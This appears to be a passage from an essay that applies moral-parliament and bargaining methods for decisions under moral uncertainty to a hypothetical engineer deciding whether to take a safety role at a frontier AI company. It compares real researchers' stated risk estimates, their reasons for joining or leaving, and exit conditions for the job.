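The deal holds only if the delegates can bind themselves to it. If the duty delegates promised to support the compromise and then voted for the outside role, that role would have a 30 per cent chance of being chosen, and their expected score would rise from 60 to 72. Each of the other groups could also gain by breaking its promise if the others kept theirs. But if all the groups broke their promises, they would return to the original lottery, which they all like less than the compromise. This is a prisoner's dilemma,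 and Newberry and Ord's procedure needs a rule against breaking promises to avoid it.

The duty delegates also gain only 7 points from the compromise, so small changes in the facts could make them refuse. If the company ignored the written limits, the job would become the ordinary safety role, and the duty delegates' score would fall from 60 to 20. If the chance of this were more than 17.5 per cent, they would prefer the lottery.

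Newberry and Ord think that parliaments are better than expected choiceworthiness at finding compromises. Suppose two views are equally credible, and one scores option A at 100 and option B at 10, while the other scores A at 10 and B at 100. Both options average 55, so a compromise that scored 50 on both views would lose. Some kinds of parliament could choose the compromise, but under proportional chances voting it seems that the delegates should reject it, because a lottery between A and B is worth 55 to each side. This voting rule helps delegates find a compromise only when the compromise is better for them than the lottery.

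### Whether she has to draw lots

Without a deal, proportional chances voting would give the engineer a 15 per cent chance of ending up in the general role, which 85 of her delegates rank last. It would be strange to settle her moral doubt at random and then take that job. In 2009, Bostrom proposed avoiding this by having the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide the outcome, while the engineer actually takes whichever option gets the most votes. Newberry and Ord keep this device. Members of a real parliament would soon notice the deception, but the engineer can stipulate that her imaginary delegates don't.

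When the delegates agree unanimously, the lottery and the count lead to the same result. The two methods can differ when the delegates for one view refuse to compromise. Suppose the duty view is absolute, and its delegates score both the ordinary and the conditional safety role at 0. The original lottery is worth 45 to them, because it gives them a 45 per cent chance of the outside role. The compromise is worth 0, so they refuse it.

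The other three groups could try to make a deal among themselves. With 70 votes for the conditional safety role and 30 for the outside role, the long-run and contractualist delegates would do better than in the original lottery. But the present-people delegates would get 0.70 × 60, or 42 points, compared with 47 without a deal, so they would refuse too.

A smaller deal is still possible, in which only the present-people and contractualist delegates vote for the conditional safety role. That role then gets 30 votes, leaving 30 for the outside role and 40 for the ordinary safety role. In a real lottery, the deal would raise the expected score from 47 to 50 for the present-people delegates and from 69 to 79.5 for the contractualists. Under Bostrom's device, however, the engineer counts the votes and takes the ordinary safety role, which the contractualists score at 60. Without the deal, the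 outside role, which they score at 100, would have won with 45 votes.

So the deception can make delegates accept a bargain that leaves them worse off. The engineer could use a real lottery and accept that it will sometimes pick a job few delegates support. Or she could keep counting votes but trust the result only when a deal has wide support, as it does when the duty view isn't absolute.

### Replacing the vote with a formula

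Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the vote and use a standard result from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what would happen if the talks failed. For each option, the engineer works out how much each view would gain compared with that point. She then chooses the option with the highest value of

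G₁^C₁ × G₂^C₂ × … × Gₙ^Cₙ,

where G₁ is the first view's gain, C₁ is her credence in that view, and ^ means "to the power of". She considers only options that leave no view worse off than the disagreement point. She also considers lotteries between options.

Because the gains are multiplied, an option gets a low result if its gain on even one view is close to zero. Rescaling a view doesn't change the order of the options. If she multiplied all of the long-run view's scores by ten, every option's result would rise by the same factor. Splitting a view in two doesn't change the order either, because the exponents of the two halves add up to the original credence.

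If the engineer uses her delegates' original lottery as the disagreement point, the conditional safety role is the only job that all four groups prefer to that lottery. The formula gives her about a 94 per cent chance of that job and a 6 per cent chance of the outside role. The outside role is the duty view's favourite, and giving it a small chance increases the product because the duty view gains least from the compromise.

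The weakest part of the method is the disagreement point, the outcome assumed if the delegates fail to agree. Failed talks between a union and an employer may lead to a strike, but failed talks between imaginary delegates have no particular result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider using the worst available score on each view, a lottery weighted by credence, or some fixed fallback such as doing nothing, but none of these is clearly right.

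Using the worst score can let a hopeless option affect the decision. In one example, Abdullah, who gives out charitable grants, is choosing among cash for poor communities, leaflets promoting veganism and a project to eradicate a disease. He is unsure whether animals count morally. A fourth applicant then proposes to look for a migraine treatment by injecting rats with random chemicals. At least one of the original projects is better than this on one of his moral views and no worse on the other. But the rat project lowers the worst score on the view that counts animals, so it could change which of the original three he chooses. He can avoid this by ignoring any option that is worse than another on one view and no better on the other.

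A more serious problem is that, when there are only two options, the formula ignores how much is at stake on each view. Suppose the engineer must choose between the ordinary safety role and the outside role. The long-run and present-people views favour the safety role and together have 55 per cent of her credence. The formula gives a 55 per cent chance of the safety role and a 45 per cent chance of the outside role, whether the disagreement point is the worst score on each view or the lottery weighted by credence. The result would be the same if the long-run view counted ten billion future people or 10¹⁶. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, gives a more everyday case, in which someone is 90 per cent confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than abstaining, and 10 per cent confident that it is seriously wrong. According to the formula, this person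 should eat meat with 90 per cent probability, however serious the wrong might be.

The formula also favours options that do fairly well on every view, but not in quite the way most people would want. A donor torn between fighting poverty and helping animals might want to split the money. If each pound does as much good as the last, the Nash solution can support a split, but it ranks this no higher than tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to the winning cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be equally happy with the coin. Their doubt seems right, since a split guarantees something for both causes.

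The formula isn't completely safe from fanaticism either. Suppose a view with 99 per cent credence would lose 1 point by giving way to a rival, and 1,000 more if the talks failed. The rival, with 1 per cent credence, would be no worse off if the talks failed than if it gave way. The formula then gives the rival its favourite option, because the 99 per cent view has so much more to lose from a breakdown. And if the engineer has even a slight credence in a view on which nothing matters, that view can't gain from any option, so the product is zero for every job and the formula can't choose between them. To exclude such a view from the talks, she would need to add a rule.

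In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the approach worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, in which each view's scores have the same spread. In the version of their paper published in 2024, they call it an open question which is better.

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) have since suggested a more natural disagreement point for decisions about money. Each view gets a share of the budget in proportion to credence, and that share is spent as the view recommends unless bargaining leads to something better on every view. In their example, Jane is torn between a view on which creating happy people is good and a view on which creating anyone is bad. If she gives half her savings to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out, and the result is worth 0 on both views.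 Giving everything to a charity that distributes malaria nets is worth 3 on each, so bargaining should lead her to fund the nets.

The engineer can divide her pay this way, though not her job. If she gave away £10,000 a year, the delegates for the long-run view would control £4,000, those for the duty view £3,000, and those for each of the other views £1,500. The delegates could then bargain over the job and the money together. The duty delegates might drop their opposition to a role at the company if much of her salary went to a campaign for a treaty.

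### A parliament in software

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a Moral Parliament Tool that lets people try several of these methods on charitable giving. Users fill the parliament with delegates for different worldviews. The settings for each worldview include the moral weight of different animals and of future people, the importance of preventing harm compared with creating benefits, and the tolerance for risk. The tool then scores 19 hypothetical projects under each worldview and divides a budget among the projects the user selects.

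Rethink Priorities set up a parliament to resemble the effective altruism movement. It used a 2019 survey in which about two-thirds of respondents identified as utilitarians. The group then compared nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. The delegates and projects stayed the same, but the results varied greatly with the method:

- Favourite theory strongly favoured preventing catastrophes.
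- Expected choiceworthiness divided the money between shrimp welfare and AI.
- Ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare.
- Approval voting, in which delegates can support as many options as they like, spread the money across all three areas.
- Nash bargaining, and a market in which each worldview spends its own share, spread it most widely of all.

The tool assumes that each project does less good per pound as it gets more money, so even a budget based on a single worldview tends to be split among several projects. This reason to diversify doesn't apply to a person choosing one job, so the engineer should not conclude from the tool that bargaining always leads to compromise.

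Factual assumptions can matter as much as the method. One of the projects, the Cassandra Fund, tries to get safety laws passed by making the public more aware of threats to humanity's survival. In a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, it did poorly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When Rethink Priorities assumed that the project's success would do ten times as much good, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still did not. The engineer is at least that uncertain about what her own work would achieve, since the two values she considered for the share of risk her research might remove differed by a factor of 100.

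Rethink Priorities' staff found it hard to agree on the settings even for a teaching tool. They also warn that the format may be a poor fit for duty-based views, whose holders may care about which acts are permissible rather than how much value those acts produce. This is a significant limitation for the engineer, because her duty and contractualist delegates hold 45 of the 100 seats.

### Who sets the agenda

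The conditional safety role changes the engineer's decision from the outside role to a job at the company, but it could win only because someone proposed it. Another proposal, such as an outside job with an agreement to test the company's models, might have attracted even more support and changed the result again. Bostrom admitted early on that he and Ord had not defined the rule for setting the agenda, according to the LessWrong discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. Newberry and Ord leave the agenda to common sense, though their delegates can add options while bargaining.

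That puts the responsibility on the engineer. If she wants to join the company, she may easily think of conditions that would make the job acceptable but struggle to think of ways to improve the outside role. A sensible precaution would be to put as much effort into improving each group's favourite job as into improving the one that attracts her.

The engineer also has a lot of freedom in choosing the parliament's rules. Newberry and Ord point out that the methods they want to improve on are equivalent to parliaments with particular rules. If the largest party has absolute power, the parliament follows the person's favourite theory. If delegates score every option honestly and can't make deals, the option with the highest total is also the one with the highest expected choiceworthiness. Newberry and Ord worry that specifying the right parliament in full may be about as hard as working out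 the ideal form of government. Because different rules can lead to different decisions, the engineer should choose hers before she sees which option would win under them.

### Decisions that don't fit together

A parliament can choose inconsistently. Suppose the engineer had three equally credible views and compared jobs two at a time. The first view ranks the general role first, the safety role second and the outside role third. The second view's order is safety, outside, general, and the third's is outside, general, safety. Two-thirds of the delegates would choose the general role over the safety role, two-thirds the safety role over the outside role, and two-thirds the outside role over the general role. If offers arrived one after another, she might change jobs repeatedly and end up where she began.

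Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show how treating decisions separately can also waste opportunities. Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate $1 million to helping local homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She gives equal weight to two moral views. On a utilitarian view, killing the one is slightly better, but preventing extinction matters much more. On a common-sense view, helping the homeless is slightly better, but not killing matters much more. If Jenny applies the Nash formula to each decision separately, she tosses a coin both times, which gives an expected score of 0 on each view. If she considers the decisions together, she can let the two die and donate to preventing extinction, which scores 9 out of 10 on both views.

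Larger decisions leave more room for such trades, but they are harder to work out. Bargaining over the engineer's whole career would let the delegates trade a few years at the company now for campaigning later. But she doesn't know what offers she will get in ten years or whether she would keep the bargain. A reasonable middle course is to include the choices she can already see, such as how much to donate, what to say in public and which job to take next.

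Expected choiceworthiness avoids cycles like these when all the scores are on one scale. Newberry and Ord accept the parliament's inconsistency as nearly unavoidable for a method that avoids fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's work on factual uncertainty, which found that every method either gives too much weight to tiny chances of enormous gains, gives too little weight to large gains or is inconsistent across choices. The inconsistency seems less of a problem for someone who makes a few major career decisions than for a government that votes every week.

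### Delegates who bluff

Delegates could also gain by misrepresenting their preferences. Suppose the duty view isn't absolute and its delegates really score the compromise at 60. They could claim to score it at 0 to try to get stricter limits or an easier exit. Almost every voting system sometimes rewards such dishonesty. Newberry and Ord say they can stipulate that it doesn't happen, just as they stipulate that the delegates believe in the lottery. One participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed that all delegates know one another's scores, which would make bluffing useless.

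Threats are harder to exclude. The present-people delegates could threaten to support a reckless job that nobody wants unless the others accepted the general role. Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail but had no full definition of it. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* also raises the questions of whether one worldview may extort another and how to write a rule against it. A natural rule would let delegates withhold their support but forbid them to vote for something they consider worse just to pressure the others. Under that rule, a duty delegate who sincerely refuses a compromise is not blackmailing anyone.

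The engineer writes all the speeches herself, so a more likely danger is that she misjudges what a view implies. If she finds the duty view inconvenient, she may give its delegates weak arguments and demands that are easy to meet. To check for this, she could ask someone who holds the view to score the jobs. If that person rejected the conditional safety role outright, her unanimous agreement would have depended on delegates she had invented to suit herself.

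### Should higher stakes bring more influence?

The number of seats a moral view gets depends only on its credence. Like range normalisation, this keeps an unlikely view from dominating because it implies enormous stakes, but it can also seem unreasonable. A participant in the LessWrong discussion imagined a single choice between two options, where the first is vastly worse on one view and a tiny bit better on a slightly more credible view. It seems that any parliament would choose the first option, because there are no other issues on which to trade votes.

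Giving extra seats to the view with more at stake would require a common scale and would bring fanaticism back. Another suggestion in the discussion was that the delegates should bargain before they know which decisions they will face. Suppose they don't yet know whether the future could contain ten billion people or 10¹⁶, and the two are equally likely. The long-run delegates could offer to give up their 40 per cent of the influence if the number is small, in return for 75 per cent if it is large. The other delegates would then have 100 per cent if the number is small and 25 per cent if it is large, an average of 62.5 per cent instead of 60. They should accept if the stakes on their own views are the same in both cases. The long-run view would then have much more influence in the engineer's actual decision if 10¹⁶ people could live, in exchange for having no say in a case where less was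 at stake.

Unfortunately, the result depends on which possibilities the delegates consider. If they also gave some chance to a future with 10³⁰ people, the long-run delegates would save their influence for that case and give it away if the number were only 10¹⁶. Those 10¹⁶ lives would then have almost no effect on the engineer's choice, because she had also considered a larger future. Until someone finds a principled way to choose the range of possibilities, it seems safer for her to keep the seats fixed and let a view gain influence over the job only by giving something up in another decision she actually faces.

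## Why people with similar and different risk estimates decide differently

The engineer's parliament chose the conditional safety role based on one estimate of the danger, one guess about how useful her work would be and one set of credences. Other people start from different inputs, and even those who agree about the danger can decide differently. In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Time reported that Geoffrey Hinton signed it alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers, while the other three kept running companies that build the technology.

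The table compares what several people have said and done. Two of them have not been mentioned earlier. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, an AI research organisation, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. "Unstated" means that the person did not address the point in the remarks compared here, though they may have done so elsewhere.

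| Person | Stated risk | Belief about own effect | Moral reason given | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future | May do the most good at Anthropic, but unsure | Good results, plus an intuition that no duty forbids it | Joined Anthropic |
| Hubinger | Over 10% for extinction within ten years | Unstated | Unstated | Stayed at Anthropic |
| Marcus Williams | 70% for extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Unstated | Unstated | Works at OpenAI |
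| Coxon | No figure | Resigning in public could help | A private company shouldn't take this gamble | Left Anthropic |
| Benton | No figure, but "we may not survive this" | Unstated | Unstated | Left Anthropic for METR |
| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | Unstated | Unstated | Society may need time to deal with the risks | Stayed and asked for ways to slow down |
| Huang | No figure | Unstated | Unstated | Runs Nvidia |

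The highest figure comes from someone who works at OpenAI, though it applies only if nobody intervenes. The two people who left Anthropic gave no figure.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Carlsmith joined Anthropic to write Claude's specification, and he raises a good objection to that work. Most of the danger from misaligned AI seems to come from systems that disobey their specifications. It is easy to write "do not take over the world" and much harder to build a system that complies. Another version of the objection grants that safe instructions are also hard to write, because a powerful system might follow them to the letter with terrible results, as in the story of King Midas. But on this version, companies will fail to make systems obey before bad instructions become the problem, so they should work on obedience first.

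Carlsmith gives both versions some weight, but replies that even an obedient model could be dangerous, and that many cases fall between plain obedience and flagrant disobedience. The specification might also affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He thinks his background suits him to the work, and he wouldn't be surprised if such documents mattered in ways he can't foresee. He doesn't estimate how much the work would lower the probability of catastrophe.

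He also wanted to find out what such a job is like. He wasn't confident that Anthropic was the best place for him, but he thought it plausible enough to try, since he had written about AI companies from a distance for years and expected to learn a lot even if he didn't stay.

The engineer's model leaves out this benefit, which can be large. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a role lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2 in 10 million a year, and an 80 per cent chance that it raises it by 1 in 10 million a year. Someone who commits to the role for ten years should expect to add 4 in 10 million to the risk. Someone who can tell after a year whether the role is harmful, and stays the full ten years only if it isn't, should expect to reduce the risk by 3.2 in 10 million. So two people who agree about the danger and about the job can rightly disagree about taking it if one trusts herself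 to notice the harm and leave, and the other doesn't.

Carlsmith thinks restraining AI development is extremely important, but he doesn't think people worried about catastrophe should work only on that. He wants someone to use the extra time to make AI safer, and he doesn't want to rely on a very long pause. People inside a company can also help the case for restraint by sharing evidence of danger.

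Carlsmith comes close to accepting the premises of the duty argument. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. But he doesn't conclude that all its employees act wrongly, relying on his intuition about people he knows. One commenter wrote that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Another answered that Carlsmith disagrees about how strong the objections are. The second commenter seems right, because Carlsmith would be contradicting himself only if he thought the duty was absolute or applied to every employee.

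### Coxon's reasons for leaving

Jacob Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pretraining. He already worried about superintelligence, according to Hindustan Times, but assumed governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary. He continued the work after a friend tried to persuade him that pretraining could be dangerous for the world. In 2026 he moved to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious, and left after four months.

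Jacob Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but he expected it would have to cut corners if the race continued. He also said AI models were becoming harder to monitor. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he had moved from training models to safety research a week before he resigned.

If that is right, the harm done by his own work is unlikely to be the whole explanation. He had just stopped doing the work his friend objected to, and he could have stayed on as a safety researcher. His public reasons were about the company and the race, which he called a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack. In the thread that NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reproduces, he wrote that trying to solve alignment at speed should require extraordinary confidence that no better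 path exists. He considers Anthropic's efforts genuine, as The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported, but believes no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

Coxon's position is close to the engineer's duty view, because he objects to a private company taking the gamble at all, however carefully. The order of his decisions also fits that view. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he first thought "I can't be part of this anymore", and only afterwards concluded that the resignation itself could be useful.

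He may also have come to doubt that a slowdown will happen. Coxon says he is a "doomer" if that means someone who thinks we will die unless we change what we are doing, which is a conditional belief. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10 per cent with a slowdown and 70 per cent without one. If she is 90 per cent sure that governments will slow development, her overall estimate is 16 per cent. If that confidence falls to 20 per cent, her estimate rises to 58 per cent, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

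Hubinger agrees with Coxon about a lot. He wrote that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one, but that it is trying its best. He leads the company's alignment research, so he may believe he can do more about the problem there than anywhere else. He may also reject the duty view. It isn't clear from his reply to Coxon whether either is true.

### Always "No", or a different answer for each role

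One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum always answers "No" when software engineers ask whether to work at a frontier AI company. The writer gives no probability of catastrophe but considers joining capabilities research one of the gravest mistakes a person can make. The writer thinks safety research is little better, because commercial pressure leads companies to use any findings to build stronger models.

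The author also rejects the plan of joining to raise the alarm later. Companies reserve their most important information for senior staff. An employee can usually give only one warning before managers move her away from sensitive work, so she may wait too long for the right moment. And signs of danger that seem obvious to her may not convince outsiders.

Coxon's resignation is evidence against part of this. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he says he revealed no secrets and only repeated in public what researchers say in private, but his warning reached a huge audience. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that two current employees publicly agreed with him, which probably gave the warning more weight. Nobody inside could have done that if everyone who was worried had already left.

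One argument for taking part is that a worried engineer is better than her likely replacement. The author answers that this depends on three beliefs. She must think that she wouldn't do the capabilities work better than the replacement, that she would make AI meaningfully safer, and that policy work elsewhere is hopeless. The author considers the third belief plainly wrong, because many policymakers are privately worried and most Americans support regulating AI. But the engineer need only think that she would achieve less in policy work, which is true of some people but not others.

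80,000 Hours accepts much of this case but makes exceptions for some roles. It thinks enlarging models with more data and computing power speeds up dangerous AI the most. Adapting finished models and building applications for them speeds it up less, though good products attract investment that pays for the next model. It also thinks some jobs in safety, security and governance may be among the best for reducing the risk, even at a company that does harm overall. By this guidance, Carlsmith's role is much easier to defend than the kind Coxon held for most of his career, which is among the worst.

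That guidance, from August 2024, also counts the skills and contacts people gain at these companies as a large benefit. The forum author replies that anyone good enough to get a machine learning research job at one of them can already do high-quality research elsewhere. By October 2026, 80,000 Hours was urging people already working at the companies to reassess their projects.

Both advisers believe that AI could cause human extinction, and neither bases their advice on a particular probability. They disagree mainly about how much good a safety researcher can do inside a company, so a better estimate of the risk wouldn't narrow their disagreement much.

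### Staying and asking for a way to slow down

The frontier company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked for those tools rather than an immediate slowdown.

Someone who accepts the signatories' reasoning has a reason to stay. If only a collective slowdown would help, one quiet resignation achieves little, while employees who support a slowdown might make it easier for their companies to agree to one. But the signatories didn't say this was why they stayed. They also gave no probability of catastrophe, so Williams could have signed the statement with his estimate of 70 per cent, and so could someone who put the risk at 1 per cent and thought the tools would be a worthwhile precaution.

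Signing *Pacing the Frontier* carried little risk, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories in a copy of the list made on 28 July had withheld their names, and only 70 had added a public comment. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that many employees want the option of slowing down, but we can't infer much from it about how dangerous they think their work is.

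Some senior staff have gone further. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Someone can believe this and keep working at the company if they expect it to slow down in time or hope to make it do so.

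### People who think the danger is small

A low risk estimate removes an objection to working on AI but doesn't give anyone a reason to do it. Scott Aaronson was working on safety at OpenAI when he gave his estimate of about 2 per cent. He, Hubinger and Williams all did safety-related work inside a company, though their estimates range from about 2 to 70 per cent. Their figures cover different periods and conditions, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

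Hindustan Times reports that Huang admired Coxon's courage and questioned his claims about the future, but it doesn't give Huang's estimate of the risk or connect his doubts to his reasons for running Nvidia. He may make AI chips because he considers the danger small, but he might do the same work if he thought the risk was 5 per cent. The newspaper also describes a wider group of "accelerationists", who think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks and that giving more people access to powerful models will reduce those risks. They may not think the danger is small, since someone can accept a considerable risk for a large enough benefit.

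### Changing one of the engineer's inputs at a time

None of these people has published a moral parliament, so nobody can test how changing one belief would affect their decisions. The engineer can run this test with her own parliament. The table shows how her delegates would vote without a deal, and whether they would all accept the conditional safety role as a compromise.

| Input changed | General role | Safety role | Outside role | Unanimous deal? |
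|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 40 | 45 | Yes |
| Risk of 5% instead of 20% | 15 | 0 | 85 | No |
| Safety work 100 times less effective | 15 | 0 | 85 | No |
| Credence of 60% in the duty view | 10 | 20 | 70 | No |

At a 5 per cent risk, the safety role raises the probability of catastrophe by 1.4 in 10 million instead of lowering it. The 40 long-run delegates now score the general, safety and outside roles at 0, 40 and 100, and the compromise at 45. They switch to the outside role, which then has 85 votes. The duty delegates score the compromise at 60. Both groups expect 85 points from a lottery weighted by votes, so they refuse the compromise. The engineer takes the outside role.

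If she keeps her estimate at 20 per cent but thinks safety work is a hundredth as effective, the safety role raises the probability of catastrophe by 1.6 in 10 million. The long-run scores, the votes and the decision are then the same as with an estimate of 5 per cent. She can therefore make the same choice as someone whose estimate is 5 per cent and choose differently from a colleague who shares her estimate of 20 per cent.

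In the last row, only her moral credences change. The long-run view gets 20 per cent, the present-people view 10, the duty view 60 and contractualism 10. The other three groups would still accept the compromise, but the lottery is now worth 74 points to the duty delegates, so they refuse. Even if the others made a deal among themselves, the outside role would have at least 60 votes. If the other three views keep their original proportions, the deal fails once her credence in the duty view passes about 40 per cent.

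She also promised herself she would test estimates of 1 and 90 per cent. At 1 per cent, the safety role looks slightly worse than at 5, so she again chooses outside work. At 90 per cent, the long-run delegates still prefer the safety role, and the deal still holds if they score the compromise at 90 points as before. The lottery is worth at most 85 points to them, because it gives them a 40 per cent chance of their favourite and a 45 per cent chance of the outside role. But many people who put the risk at 90 per cent also think that safety research hardly helps. If it is a hundred times less effective than she assumed, the role slightly raises the risk even at 90 per cent, and the long-run delegates go back to preferring the outside role.

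The result at 5 per cent assumes that the harm from speeding up AI doesn't shrink when the danger is smaller. If the harm shrinks in proportion to the danger, the long-run delegates would still favour the safety role, and the deal could hold.

### Three ways in which an estimate affects a decision

A higher risk estimate is a reason to do safety work, inside or outside a company, because there is more risk to remove. If a safety researcher removes a millionth of the risk, she lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.5 in 10 million when the risk is 5 per cent, 2 in 10 million when it is 20 per cent, and 9 in 10 million when it is 90 per cent.

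A higher estimate can also make a duty apply. If the duty applies above a risk of 1 in 10,000, someone whose estimate rises from one in a million to 1 per cent should start to think that it applies to them. A further rise to 90 per cent makes breaking the duty worse but crosses no new threshold.

The risk estimate also affects how many lives a delay would lose, because hurrying saves lives only if the launch succeeds. On the present-people view, each minute gained saves about 112 lives in expectation at a 5 per cent risk, 94 at 20 per cent and 12 at 90 per cent. The case for hurrying therefore weakens only a little between 5 and 20 per cent, unless waiting would also make the launch safer. Carlsmith thinks it would, and that even an entirely selfish person should probably want to delay superintelligence by at least a few years.

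These effects can lead people to opposite decisions. Suppose two engineers at an AI company both raise their estimates from one in a million to 20 per cent after the same alarming experiment. One cares most about the long run and moves to the safety team, because there now seems to be far more risk to prevent. The other holds the duty view and resigns, because she now believes that the company is imposing a serious risk on everyone. An observer who knew only their new estimates couldn't predict which of them would leave.

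### When the job changes the estimate

People's decisions can also affect their risk estimates. Some experts consulted by 80,000 Hours warned against joining a frontier AI company because colleagues may influence employees' views. Carlsmith takes this seriously, and was glad to have published his main views before joining Anthropic. But he wouldn't promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, since he might learn that they were right. If his estimate fell from 20 per cent to 10 after two years there, outsiders would struggle to tell whether he had responded to good evidence or absorbed his colleagues' attitudes.

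Not all employees become complacent. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on overseeing AI systems, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, according to International Business Times Australia. Senior staff may see more alarming evidence. They may also have been more worried to begin with, because people who left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic, and later recruits may have joined for other reasons. Or less worried employees may have left before reaching senior posts.

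The average risk estimate inside a company can change just because people leave. Suppose half of its 100 researchers put the risk at 5 per cent and half at 35, for an average of 20. If 25 of the more worried researchers resign, the average among the rest falls to 15 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. Surveys of employees before and after the resignations would make it look as though working there had reassured people.

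Leaving a company can bias people's risk estimates, just as pay and shares can. A researcher who has publicly given up a job has a motive to keep believing the danger is severe. To separate these influences, a study would have to ask people for their estimates before they applied and again a few years later, including those the companies turned down.

### What public statements can show

Reporters sometimes change what people said. A summary above The Korea Times' article on Coxon attributes the estimate of more than 10 per cent to Anthropic, but the article correctly gives it as Hubinger's own. The Free Press Journal reports the figure as the risk without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, but the post that other outlets quote doesn't include this condition. Anyone comparing Hubinger with Williams would get a different impression from each version.

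The timing of a statement matters too. Hinton's remark about a 10 per cent risk dates from 2026, three years after he left Google, so it doesn't show what he believed when he decided to leave.

People's silence is hard to interpret. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that stopped them from criticising the company or even mentioning the agreement, so the silence of someone who left before then is weak evidence that they had no complaint. Some people who leave also keep working on the problem. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI's safety team and started a group that forecasts how AI might develop, and Benton went to METR. Their departures show that they preferred to work outside AI companies, but people with different risk estimates and moral views could share that preference.

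Those who do speak may have mixed motives. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested that some of the warnings could be "PR and marketing" before Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Coxon denies that the fear is a marketing stunt, and both could be right about different people. Reporters also hear mostly from people who resign dramatically or hold senior posts, and rarely from engineers who quietly turned down an offer.

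Coxon gave up Anthropic shares by resigning two months before they would have vested, which is much better evidence of sincerity than an anonymous signature on a statement that his employer had endorsed. His resignation doesn't show that he is right about the danger or that people who stay are insincere, since some of them may believe that leaving would mean giving up their best chance of preventing a catastrophe.

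## Setting conditions for joining, staying and leaving

The engineer's delegates agreed on a safety role with written limits and exit conditions, but the case for it is weak. She estimates that the ordinary version of the role lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2 in 10 million in some ways and raises it by 1.6 in 10 million in others. A decision that close should be easy to reverse. She should write down what she believes before she starts, because the job may change what she finds convincing even if she intends to keep an open mind.

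One page would be enough to record her estimate of the risk, her guesses about how much the role helps and harms, her credence in each moral view and, in a single sentence, her reason for taking the job. Next to each entry she would note what would change it. She would also set dates for reviewing the page, perhaps after six months and then every year. Without fixed dates she would probably reconsider only after something alarming, and might miss problems that develop slowly.

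Someone outside the company should have a copy and check the engineer's reasoning at each review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bars outside reviewers of the company's risk reports from having a financial interest in Anthropic, or a relative, romantic partner or housemate who works there. The engineer could choose her reader by the same standard. She should word her conditions so that she can tell the reader whether one has been met without revealing confidential information.

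### Three kinds of exit condition

Her reasons for taking the job depend on facts, moral views and how the company behaves, so she needs at least one exit condition for each.

| Kind | She reconsiders the job if... | What she checks |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | the role removes less than 8 in 10 million of the risk | how often managers act on her team's warnings |
| Moral | her credence in the duty view passes 40 per cent | which argument changed her mind |
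| Institutional | the company drops or ignores a written limit on her work | the current limits against the copy she kept |

The factual condition comes from her model, in which the role changes the probability of catastrophe by *a*(1 − *p*) − *sp*. The role has no net effect when *s* = *a*(1 − *p*)/*p*. With a 20 per cent risk and *a* at 2 in 10 million, that is 2 × 0.8/0.2, or 8 in 10 million. She had assumed that *s* was 10 in 10 million, so the role stops helping if her research is a fifth less effective than she hoped. She should leave sooner if she has a good alternative. If an outside role would remove 1 in 10 million of the risk and do no harm, the break-even value of *s* rises to 9 in 10 million.

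These numbers are only a rough guide, because the threshold depends on two other guesses. If the harm is 2.5 in 10 million instead of 2, the threshold rises to 10 and the role does no good. If her risk estimate falls to 15 per cent, the threshold rises to about 11, so she would have a reason to leave even though the danger looks smaller. But if the harm from speeding up AI shrinks along with the danger, the same fall raises the threshold only to 8.5, and she could stay.

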